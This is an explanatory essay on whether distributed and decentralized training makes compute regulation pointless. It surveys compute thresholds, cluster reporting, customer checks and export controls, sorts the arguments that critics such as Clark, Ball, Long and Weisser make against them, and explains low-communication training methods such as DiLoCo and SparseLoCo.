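# Does decentralized training make compute regulation pointless?

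## Compute rules and what they assume about training

Compute regulation governs artificial intelligence through the computing power that developers need to build it. Governments have tried four kinds of compute rules. They attach legal duties to any model whose training took more than a set amount of computation, require owners to report very large chip clusters, ask cloud companies to check who is renting large amounts of hardware, and restrict which countries can buy advanced AI chips.

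Lawmakers wrote most compute rules on the assumption that a large model is trained in one big data center run by one company. Engineers have since trained models across several distant sites, and some groups have trained smaller ones on hardware that contributors pool over the ordinary internet. Some critics conclude that compute rules cannot work. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which rule they mean and what its drafters assumed about training.

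### Counting operations and converting them to chips

Training a neural network takes a very large number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, which adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is easily confused with FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed in operations per second. A law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens training compute to the distance a car has covered, as opposed to how fast it can go. Even a small number of chips can therefore reach a large total if they run for long enough.

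The number that recurs in American law is 10^26 FLOP. To see what it means in hardware, take the H100, a data-center chip from Nvidia that serves as a common yardstick. During training an H100 gets through about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That is roughly 40 percent of its rated maximum at 16-bit precision, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Then

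10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 29,000 H100s 100 days. The same run would take 29 days with 100,000 chips and almost eight years with 1,000. At an illustrative rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth as high, equivalent to about 2,900 chips running for 100 days.

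Lawmakers care about the compute count because it tells them something about a model before anyone has tested it. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters, a pattern described by scaling laws. The model's abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, whose small versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way the tests are scored. Compute is therefore a rough proxy for ability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, an inspector can check it afterwards, and a high threshold spares universities and small firms. The article recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers a closer look, with some mechanism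 for updating it.

Published estimates and laws count training compute differently. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad mass of data, and leave out test runs and later refinement. The EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's law counts the original run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The same model could therefore exceed the threshold under one law but not under another law with the same threshold.

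### Four kinds of rule and where they stand

Compute thresholds are the best known of the four and have the longest legislative record.

| Measure | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 | Revoked by President Trump in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (June 2024) | 10^25 | Law; duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
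| California SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26 | Law; took effect in January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, US House (July 2026 text) | 10^26 | Bill, not enacted |

Crossing the compute threshold has different consequences under each rule. Under the Biden administration's order, a developer had to tell the federal government about the training run and share the results of safety tests. EU law presumes that a model above 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Developers must publish what they know about a new model's risks, and the largest must also publish the safety procedures they follow. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

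Federal compute rules are still only proposals. The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a regulator with power to raise the bill's 10^26 threshold by rule as models grow. An older proposal for a testing program in the Department of Energy uses the same threshold but would let only Congress change it, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count it among three serious frontier AI bills before Congress in early December. The other two are the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE draft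 goes beyond a threshold and would let a federal AI center require companies to stick to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", of which compute is the obvious one to limit.

Most of these laws do not rely on compute alone. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with large revenues, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a separate federal draft in which even basic "frontier developer" status starts at $50 million in revenue. In the July text of the FRONTIER Act, annual audits apply to developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The drafters evidently expected that anyone able to train a model with more than 10^26 operations would be rich. A loose network of volunteers with no revenue could cross that threshold and still escape most of the laws' requirements.

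The second kind of rule, cluster reporting, requires the owner of a very large set of chips to declare its capacity, whatever the chips are used for. Executive Order 14110 contained such a duty, which ended with the rest of the order. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill that lapsed without passing, shows how drafters framed it. The bill defined a "covered data center" as "physically co-located machines" with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Because the machines had to be co-located, a company with five separate sites of 40,000 chips each would own twice the listed capacity but have no covered data center. The capacity threshold is also high relative to the training threshold, since the 29,000 chips in the example above would reach 10^26 operations in 100 days while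 staying far below it.

"Know your customer" rules, borrowed from banking, would require cloud providers to identify anyone who rents enough hardware to train a large model. California's SB 1047, a forerunner of SB 53 that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed this requirement on operators of large clusters. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), contrasts SB 1047, which would have covered compute providers and auditors as well as developers, with SB 53, which binds only developers. Executive Order 14110 had also told the Commerce Department to draft a reporting rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies, but the order's revocation withdrew that instruction.

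Of the four, chip export controls have been in use the longest. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the terms several times. Enforcement is a current political issue. Hashim and colleagues report that in the first week of December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion.

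### Why compute looked governable

The usual justification for all four rules comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. It compares the three inputs needed to build an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms, like a finished model, are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost and many people can use at once. Chips are physical objects, so two developers can't both have the same ones.

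They then identify four properties that make compute a good place to intervene. It is *detectable*, because large-scale training often takes thousands of specialized chips in a big data center that draws a lot of power. It is *excludable*, because a supplier can refuse to provide chips, whereas nobody can easily take back a published algorithm. It is *quantifiable*, so a developer can measure and report it and a regulator can verify the figure. Its *supply chain is concentrated*, because a handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and production is slow to expand.

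The four kinds of rule depend on these properties to different degrees, so undermining one property does not weaken every rule equally. A compute threshold depends mostly on quantifiability, though it also requires some way to find developers who don't report. Cluster reporting and customer checks depend on detectability, since somebody has to notice the large installation or the large order. Export controls depend on excludability and the narrow supply chain, and in principle they would work even if nobody could see what a chip was doing once installed.

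Sastry and colleagues did not present compute as a complete answer. They listed several threats to their own proposals, including evasion, progress in algorithms and hardware, and small specialized models that are dangerous despite using little training compute. They also advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone. In a footnote, they define a "cluster" as any computing power that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart, and note that AI clusters typically sit in large data centers because communication between distant machines is inefficient. Compute is therefore detectable partly because of an engineering constraint, which engineers have been working to loosen with low-communication training, a family of methods that reduce how often, or how much, machines must exchange data.

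### Distributed and decentralized training

Two different kinds of developer use the same methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposed separate names for the two cases because policy writers kept conflating them. (Egan was also one of the earlier paper's nineteen authors, so the critique is not hostile to compute governance.) In *distributed training*, one organization trains a model across several distant sites and coordinates the whole process. In *decentralized training*, many independent contributors supply the hardware, usually over the internet, with little or no central coordination.

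The terms are confusing partly because engineers have long called any training on more than one chip "distributed", which covers every frontier model, even one trained in a single building. Kryś and colleagues instead classify training runs by the number of locations and the number of parties involved. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was trained by one party at one location. Their example of distributed training is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across multiple data centers but controlled alone. Their example of decentralized training is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters organized by the startup Prime Intellect. Many contributors supplied its chips, which were on different continents and communicated at ordinary internet speeds.

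Large companies and the startups behind decentralized training also have different motives. Large companies spread training across sites mainly because they cannot get enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest runs in 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Several medium-sized sites are easier to power than a single enormous one. The startups want to let outsiders build and collectively own models that might one day compete with those of the large companies.

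For regulation, the number of parties in a training run matters more than the number of sites. When OpenAI trains a model at several sites, the operations still add up to one total and a known company is still responsible for it, so SB 53 applies as it would to a single site. Training across sites does weaken cluster reporting rules that count only machines at the same site. Decentralized training raises a harder problem, because someone must be legally responsible. The FRONTIER Act's duties fall on an "entity" that has trained a frontier model or started to, and in a run with hundreds of contributors it may be unclear who that is, or whether anyone involved knows the total compute. Customer checks also become less effective if each contributor rents only a little hardware or already owns it.

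Kryś and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that no training system had yet become fully decentralized. INTELLECT-1 had many contributors, but it also had an investor-backed company, Prime Intellect, which a regulator could have contacted. Decentralization is better seen as a matter of degree, and the hardest cases for a regulator have yet to appear.

People who confuse the two kinds of training can easily argue from the wrong example. GPT-4.5 is evidence that a very large model can be trained across several sites, but its developer was one of the richest AI companies in the world and could not have escaped notice by spreading the work across distant data centers. Separate contributors trained INTELLECT-1 together over slow connections, but at a far smaller scale. Neither case is evidence that separate contributors can train a very large model together.

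## The futility argument and who makes it

Critics have made the case against compute rules in newsletters, podcasts, startup essays and a few academic papers, and most of them state only part of it. Put in order, the parts form what can be called the futility argument:

1. Developers can train large models on scattered hardware.
2. Developers outside the regulated companies can gather enough of that hardware.
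3. Governments cannot detect or stop such training.
4. Compute rules work only if large training runs are few, visible and stoppable.
5. Compute rules are therefore pointless.

The first three steps are claims about engineering, about who can get chips, and about enforcement. Any of them could be false today and true in five years. Step 4 concerns how the rules are supposed to work. Under it, the rules need three conditions to hold together, so if step 4 is correct, a critic only has to show that one of them fails. But for the conclusion to cover thresholds, cluster reporting, customer checks and export controls, step 4 has to be correct for each of them, and export controls do not depend on anyone being able to see a training run. There is also a gap between what developers *can* do and what the rules achieve in practice, which depends on how many developers would take the trouble.

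None of the people below sets out all five steps. Some of them would reject the conclusion, and one of the best-known opponents of AI regulation makes a different argument.

### A diagnosis that both sides share

An early and blunt version of the argument came from inside the industry that the rules target. In *Import AI 367* (April 2024), an issue of his own newsletter, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic described a Google experiment with a method called DiPaCo. Google's researchers split a language model into modules and trained it on 256 separate groups of chips, each an eighth the size of the group a conventional run needed. The resulting model predicted text about as well as a conventional model with 1.3 billion parameters and took 45 percent less time to train.

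This was a tiny model even in 2024, but Clark was interested in where the research was heading. He wrote that a lot of AI policy depends on the idea that models "live in one big data center" and that governments can control such places "because there aren't many of them", which is roughly step 4. He went on, "You know what breaks this policy approach? Really effective distributed training". He also found it ironic that Google, a company lawmakers had very much in mind, had a strong motive to develop the methods that would undermine their rules, because it wanted to train systems too large for any existing data center.

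Clark did not conclude that governments should drop compute rules. The "really effective" methods he had in mind did not exist yet. His example was also a single company, which could still report its total compute.

A year later, in April 2025, Clark reported in Import AI that Prime Intellect had begun a reinforcement-learning run (training that rewards a model for good answers) for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. The run had eighteen contributors across America, Australia and Northern Europe. Clark observed that AI policy relies on the idea that only a very small number of organizations can mass enough compute to train powerful systems. He then stated step 2 of the argument as a possibility, writing that "loose federations of organizations pooling compute" might join that small number if models like INTELLECT-2 turned out to be good and made money.

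Governance researchers read the trend similarly. Kryś and colleagues warn that decentralized training could spread dangerous capabilities more widely and make training runs harder to detect and shut down, but they say export controls "remain relevant". Some developers treat the same analysis as a reason to build decentralized systems. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), a technical paper on one such system, lists the four properties that Sastry and colleagues thought made compute governable, then claims that decentralized training "attacks this bottleneck directly". The paper makes this claim conditional on engineers first finding a way to break training into pieces that consumer hardware can handle.

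### Hiding a run and stopping a run

Step 3 combines the claim that governments cannot detect scattered training with the claim that they cannot stop it. The policy writer Dean Ball worries mainly about detection, while Alexander Long, of the startup Pluralis Research, has written mainly about whether governments can stop it. They also have different kinds of training in mind.

Ball published *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in October 2024. By "decentralized" he meant one developer using several data centers, which Kryś and colleagues would call distributed training. His main example was customer checks. Checking every customer of every data center would be a huge burden, so drafters exempt customers who use little compute. SB 1047's checks, for instance, would have applied only to customers using enough compute to train a model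 that the bill covered. Ball objected that such a limit gives anyone who wants to avoid the rule "precise instructions" for doing so. They can split a training run into three or four pieces, or many more, and run each at a different data center, under the limit.

If a developer splits the 29,000 H100s in the earlier example equally among four cloud companies, each company sees a customer using about 7,250 chips, a quarter of the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to build controls into chips, calls this "compute structuring", after money launderers' practice of breaking up large transactions to stay below the amount that banks must report.

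Ball acknowledged that a developer might not be able to divide a run among data centers that belong to different companies, which the trick requires. He added that nobody knew how many sites a run could span, how far apart they could be, or whether different types of chip could work together. He mentioned the extreme case of training that resembles Folding@Home, a project in which millions of people lent spare capacity on their devices to simulate how proteins fold, but called it unlikely. How far decentralized training would advance was "anyone's guess", but he expected progress because almost everyone in AI wanted it: large companies short of electricity at any one site, universities with a few hundred chips each, startups, and Chinese developers working under American export controls.

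He drew a similarly limited conclusion, that thresholds were a reasonable way to identify the models the four largest AI companies would train over the next couple of years, but a poor basis for lasting rules. He had held that view before he wrote about scattered hardware, chiefly because compute keeps getting cheaper and developers keep needing less of it, and he worried that heavier control would drive development "into the dark". But in his April 2024 essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, he accepted that governments could keep reporting requirements for models at "frontier compute" levels, so he did not think all compute rules were pointless.

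Long (2024) wrote in *Decentralized Training Looms* that there was "no core technical blocker" to decentralized training, and described his goal as an open, uncensored competitor to the few companies that dominate the field. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) proposes a network with nobody in charge, where many contributors supply computing power and receive part-ownership of the model in return. He argues that volunteers alone could never match the big companies, but that a network that paid its members could gather far more hardware than any one company owns, and he cites Bitcoin mining as evidence.

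On the engineering, his paper is more careful than the slogan about blockers suggests. It lists five things that a truly decentralized system must do:

- run over ordinary internet connections
- train models too large for any single machine
- let machines join and leave at will
- keep working when some participants are saboteurs
- combine hardware of unequal power

By the end of 2024, researchers had shown many of these separately, but no system did all five, and nobody had shown them working together on a model of 100 billion parameters or more. In Long's view, the remaining obstacles required engineering effort, and there was no barrier in principle.

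Long's paper treats Step 3 as a hazard, which he calls the "No-Off Problem". The operator of a data center can cut the power, but a model stored in pieces on many machines keeps running as long as enough of them stay online, and their owners earn money by keeping them online. Long considers this "the core risk" of his own proposal. He adds that outsiders might still derail a training run by repeatedly joining it and contributing false results, but only if the network's checks on its members are imperfect. He nevertheless argues that total risk would fall, because more people would share control of the most powerful models and the training data and methods would be public. In the workshop version, *Position Paper*, Long (2024) writes that decentralization "circumvents centralized governance efforts". He offers this as a reason to study the dangers and does not argue for repealing anything.

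A regulator could probably watch Long's network easily, because its data and methods are public by design and it has to attract contributors. Prime Intellect, for example, put a live dashboard of the INTELLECT-2 run on its website. But the regulator could not find a person able to switch the network off. Ball's split run would be hard to notice, though a court could order the one developer behind it to stop. The futility argument would be strongest for a run that is both secret and ownerless. Neither writer describes such a run in any detail, and it is hard to see how anyone would recruit thousands of strangers to it without being noticed.

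### The people building the networks

Vincent Weisser, who founded Prime Intellect with Johannes Hagemann, states the full conclusion most clearly. In *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*, an early 2025 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he called trying to regulate compute "extremely naive" and "extremely dangerous". He said that, given decentralized training, compute governance "makes 0 sense, especially how it's done right now".

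Part of Weisser's case is step 2. He said that besides the handful of giant clusters there is a "gigantic long tail of compute" in smaller data centers and people's homes, and Prime Intellect had just trained a model across continents. But much of what he said was about relocation. He argued that if one country regulates compute, the chips go somewhere else, much as Bitcoin miners moved to the United States and other places after China banned them. He named Malaysia and Singapore as freer countries where compute was already booming. Relocation may well be a problem for regulators, but it would be the same problem if every model were trained in a single building, because it depends on national borders and has little to do with low-communication training.

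Weisser cited Clark in support, saying that Clark had commented on Prime Intellect's work and thought advocates of compute governance "need to update". Clark is much milder in his own newsletters, where he describes assumptions that could fail if the new methods work well enough.

In the same interview, Hagemann explained that anyone contributing to a training run needed equipment such as a full server of A100 or H100 chips, because of the memory involved. Weisser thought a MacBook might eventually help generate synthetic data, but that was not the company's main focus. So when Weisser called regulation naive, his company's training runs depended mostly on data-center chips, the kind that export controls restrict. He also had a commercial interest, since Prime Intellect runs a marketplace for rented compute. He did not oppose all regulation, and thought closed models should face stricter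 rules than open ones because outsiders cannot inspect them.

In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, Jake Brukhman (2026) makes the case in geopolitical terms. He presents decentralized networks as a third competitor alongside the United States and China, gaining faster than either. He argues that a network of millions of devices, unlike a data center, cannot be "outspent, sanctioned, or seized". This covers the first two steps and the half of step 3 about stopping a run. Brukhman hedges much less than Long, although he acknowledges Clark's view that decentralized training is still behind the frontier. He never mentions compute thresholds, so readers have to draw the conclusion about regulation themselves.

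Brukhman is the founder and chief executive of CoinFund, a venture capital firm that invests in decentralized AI companies, as a note under the article discloses. Long also thanks him for comments on the 2024 essay, so the two are not entirely independent. In June 2026 Live Bitcoin News reported that Brukhman had pointed to Anthropic's compliance with American export controls as proof that governments were tightening their grip on AI. This is hard to reconcile with the futility argument, because if controls on a large company tighten a government's grip, they have some effect.

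Other builders have said little about regulation. Nous Research, which makes open AI models, says its DisTrO method cuts communication between chips by three to four orders of magnitude (quoted in Willison, 2024, *27th August 2024*). On a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous said the project began with a worry, which was about Meta rather than any government: "What if we don't get Llama 4?" (Peng, Quesnelle and Midha, 2024, *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models*). If Meta stopped releasing its freely available Llama models, open-source developers would have no way to keep up. Nous did not have the 20,000 H100s it would need to train a replacement, but it did have a large community of people willing to lend their chips, which were connected only by the internet.

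Nous Research's later writing comes closer to politics. *From Black Box to Glass House* argues for open-source AI so that "no entity can hijack or veto technological progress", and a government could be such an entity. *Democratizing AI* describes Psyche, the network Nous built for training by many contributors, as "censorship-resistant". Nous thus aims to make step 3 true, but it was not yet true at launch. *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* says that Nous would screen contributors during the test phase and open the network to everyone over time, so until then a regulator could contact Nous.

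### Objections that rest on other grounds

Guillaume Verdon, the best-known voice of effective accelerationism, objects to compute rules for reasons other than futility. This is unexpected, because effective accelerationists want AI to develop as fast as possible and seem the people most likely to make the futility argument. Verdon founded the chip startup Extropic and posts online as "Based Beff Jezos". In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, he attacked the Biden administration's executive order, saying everybody would have to register "their GPU and their big matrices with the government". This exaggerated the order, whose reporting duties applied only to very large training runs and clusters. He complained that the extra friction would put off hackers who might later make important discoveries, and that safety is "the perfect cover for centralization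 of power".

That is close to the opposite of futility. Verdon fears that regulation would keep AI in a few hands, which an unenforceable rule would not do. The two views are compatible if the rules burden the law-abiding and miss everyone else, which is roughly what Weisser thinks. Reason's later *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) introduces his aim as artificial general intelligence beyond the control of any single company or government. Its title raises the question of whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", a reference to the American right to bear arms. Concentration of power is also a central subject of a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, his debate with a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Verdon does expect computing to spread out in time, but he told Fridman that this would come from denser hardware, which his company is trying to build.

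Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, would rather regulate particular uses of AI than govern AI as such, though he is easy to mistake for a futility theorist. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) argues that "AI" is a loose label for many applications of computing that all depend on the same global system of devices, networks, data and software. Anyone who wants to govern AI as such must therefore govern the whole system. In a later paper, Mueller examines five proposals for doing so and concludes that governing AI "means total control of distributed computing". He thinks such schemes are either infeasible or would require a dangerous concentration of power.

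Mueller uses "distributed computing" to mean ordinary networked computing, not spreading a training run across sites, so his argument would be the same if every model were trained in one place. He reaches a conclusion close to step 5 without needing steps 1 to 3. The weak point is the scope of his premise. Governing everything that people call AI may take total control, but requiring a few rich companies to publish their safety procedures, as California does, is a much smaller undertaking.

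### Three strengths of claim

People who say that distributed training defeats compute rules can mean at least three things, and the evidence they need differs a great deal.

People who call compute regulation pointless may mean that some developers can avoid some of the rules. A single workable loophole proves this. Ball's split orders would be one, if the engineering allows it, and the Senate bill that counted only "physically co-located" machines contained another. Loopholes call for better drafting. A legislature could, for example, count all of a company's sites together or have cloud providers compare their records of large customers.

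People who call compute regulation pointless may mean that the rules *will become obsolete*, which is a forecast based on a trend. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a clear version of this argument, which is that if distributed training continues to scale, the physical detectability of frontier training runs "could erode within a decade". It describes this as the strongest sceptical position in the literature and one that supporters of compute governance have to answer. In April 2025, Clark predicted in *Import AI* that there would be a distributed run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by that December, and in March 2026 he covered a run of 72 billion in *ImportAI 449*. So the size of these models is growing roughly as he expected. Growth alone does not make a rule obsolete, though, because the largest companies are scaling up too. Distributed networks would have to close the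 gap, or at least train models dangerous enough for governments to care about.

Or they may mean that the rules are *pointless now*. That would be true only if outsiders were already training the models the rules are meant to cover, or if the rules achieved nothing even against the large companies that train those models today.

| Speaker | Steps asserted | Claim about compute rules |
|---|---|---|
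| Clark | 1, if the methods improve; 2 as a possibility; 4 | Could become obsolete |
| Ball | 1, for several data centers; "cannot detect" as a possibility | Leak; thresholds will not last |
| Long | 1, 2 and "cannot stop" | Decentralization gets around governance; no call for repeal |
| Quesnelle (Nous) | 1, with 2 as an aim | None |
| Weisser (Prime Intellect) | 1, 2, parts of 3, and 5 | Pointless now |
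| Brukhman | 1, 2 and "cannot stop" | None stated |
| Mueller | A broader form of 5, without 1 to 3 | Infeasible or dangerously centralizing |
| Verdon | None | Harmful because they concentrate power |

Only Weisser bases the strongest claim on decentralized training. When he made it, the main example was INTELLECT-1, which was far too small to reach any general compute threshold then in force or under discussion. No rule had been aimed at models of that size, so none had failed when INTELLECT-1 was trained.

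## How training can be spread over slow connections

Step 1 of the futility argument is the engineering claim that developers can train large models on scattered hardware. An H100 does the same arithmetic in a garage as in a data center, but communication is harder. Machines that train a model together have to exchange their results constantly, and an ordinary internet connection is roughly a thousand times slower than the links inside a data center.

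### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers normally spread training over many machines by *data parallelism*. Each machine, or tightly connected group of machines, holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica. At every step, each replica processes a different share of the next batch of tokens (words or pieces of words). From its share it computes a gradient, which indicates how to change each parameter to predict the text better. The replicas average their gradients and all make the same change, so they begin the next step with identical models. The gradient has one number for each parameter, so it is as large as the model, and no replica can start the next step until the exchange is complete.

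A calculation in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI, shows how badly this suits a home connection. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, which makes roughly 235,000 updates. Home connections typically upload about 60 megabits per second. If each number in the gradient takes 32 bits and the data has to travel out and back, then

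2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per update

235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years.

Engineers would have to shrink those exchanges almost 20,000-fold to fit them into 100 days. Without any shrinking, a 60-megabit connection could synchronize only a tiny model, with at most about 600 million parameters, in ten minutes.

Unreliable machines are a separate problem. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from Alexander Long's startup Pluralis Research, explains that standard training software assumes a fixed set of machines. If one drops out during an exchange, the whole job stops and must restart from its last saved copy. Meta's 54-day run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions, even though Meta owned all the hardware. Volunteers' machines come and go every few minutes. Epoch AI considers this a hard but solvable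 engineering problem, and less important than bandwidth.

### Exchanging results less often

The most influential answer is to let the replicas work alone for long stretches. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted this idea from federated learning, a set of methods for training one model on data that stays on many separate devices. DiLoCo stands for "Distributed Low-Communication". One round goes as follows:

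1. Every worker receives the same shared model, θ. A worker can be a single server or a whole data center, and its own chips still exchange data at full speed.
2. Each worker trains its copy on its own share of the data for *H* steps, without contacting the others. Douillard and colleagues mostly used *H* = 500.
3. Each worker *i* then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which gives its total change: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
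4. The workers average their changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) ÷ *k*, where *k* is the number of workers.
5. An "outer" optimizer uses this average to update the shared model. It also carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds (a technique called Nesterov momentum), and the new shared model starts the next round.

The workers communicate only in steps 4 and 5, so with *H* = 500 they exchange data 500 times less often than in ordinary data parallelism. The replicas drift apart between exchanges, which could easily have produced worse models. In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model with 150 million parameters to a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same compute and data. Increasing the gap between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent.

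The experiments were small, with models of 60 to 400 million parameters, but even at that scale they suggested that adding more workers brings diminishing returns. When Douillard and colleagues went from eight workers to 64 and kept the number of steps per worker the same, they used eight times as much compute, but perplexity barely improved, from 15.02 to 14.96.

Exchanging less often does not by itself make it practical to train a very large model over a home connection. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which a 671-billion-parameter model with 300 steps between exchanges still needed 1.7 gigabits per second to keep its chips busy half the time, about 28 times a typical home upload speed. Ordinary data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second. A company can arrange a few gigabits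 per second between two data centers without much difficulty, so DiLoCo helps companies with several sites more than it helps people with a computer at home.

### Sending fewer bits

Engineers can also make each exchange smaller. *Quantization* stores every number with less precision, for example in 8 or 4 bits instead of 32. *Sparsification* sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest changes.

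SparseLoCo, the method behind the largest decentralized run so far, does both on top of DiLoCo's long stretches of local work. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it divides the model's parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. The full 32-bit version would take 131,072 bits, 146 times as many. The replicas also exchange data only once every 30 steps. Together, these savings reduce the data sent by a factor of about 4,400, which is more than a fifth of the factor of almost 20,000 in Epoch AI's example.

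Throwing away 98 percent of the changes would normally ruin a model. SparseLoCo avoids this with *error feedback*, a running store of whatever the worker has not yet sent:

new store = β × old store + this round's change − what the worker sent

Before choosing what to send, the worker multiplies its store of unsent changes by β and adds the new change. A parameter that needs a small but steady adjustment may not be sent for several rounds, but the unsent amounts build up until they are large enough to send. Lidin and colleagues set β to 0.95, so stored amounts shrink by only 5% each round.

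Nous Research's DeMo ("decoupled momentum"), the published method behind its DisTrO system, is related to this approach. It sends the large changes first and lets small ones accumulate. Unlike DiLoCo, it exchanges data at every step, so it can reduce communication only by making the messages smaller.

Simple compression has limits. When Google researchers reduced the changes in a DiLoCo-style run from 16 bits to 4, the model's error rose by less than a tenth of a percent. It rose by 32 percent at 2 bits and by 83 percent at 1 bit. SparseLoCo works with 2 bits, probably because error feedback later recovers much of what the rounding loses.

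### Sending while computing

In the original DiLoCo, all the workers stop, send everything at once and wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), also from Google, divides the model into fragments and synchronizes them in turn while training continues. This spreads out the traffic and avoids most of the waiting. According to Epoch AI, this method combined with 4-bit numbers cuts the bandwidth needed about 100-fold compared with data parallelism.

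The workers still had to synchronize at the same time, so one slow site could delay the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the latest of Google's designs, removes that requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own pace and sends fragments to a central synchronizer. The synchronizer waits briefly, merges whatever has arrived, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends the result back. If a learner fails, the others continue training. When the failed learner returns, it copies a recent version of the model from a neighbor.

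Google's team trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens this way, with eight learners. The model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training, and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 58.7. The team also calculated the connection speed needed between eight data centers to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time. For a model of this size, with training steps that take one second, data parallelism would need 198 gigabits per second. The new method would need 3.3, or 0.84 if it also sent each number in 4 bits.

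The team then tested the method over real distances. Eight learners in the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains trained a 12-billion-parameter model at about the same speed as eight learners in one building. Data parallelism over the same connections was more than ten times slower. The team acknowledges that this comparison is somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would have reserved more bandwidth. The paper's results for 2.4 million chips come from simulated failures, and the team physically used only thousands of chips.

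This is good evidence for distributed training but weaker evidence for decentralized training, because Google owned and trusted the chips and ran the synchronizer. Even 0.84 gigabits per second is also 14 times a typical home upload speed.

### Splitting a model between machines

All of the methods so far require every worker to hold a complete copy of the model, which rules out most home computers. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, including the gradients and the optimizer's records, so a model with 72 billion parameters needs more than a terabyte, while a good gaming graphics card has 24 or 32 gigabytes.

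*Pipeline parallelism* gets around this by splitting up the model. A language model's layers run in sequence, so one machine can hold the first few, another the next few, and so on. Each machine sends its intermediate results (activations) to the next, and gradients come back the other way. But the machines exchange this data for every small batch, which would normally be more traffic than a home connection can handle.

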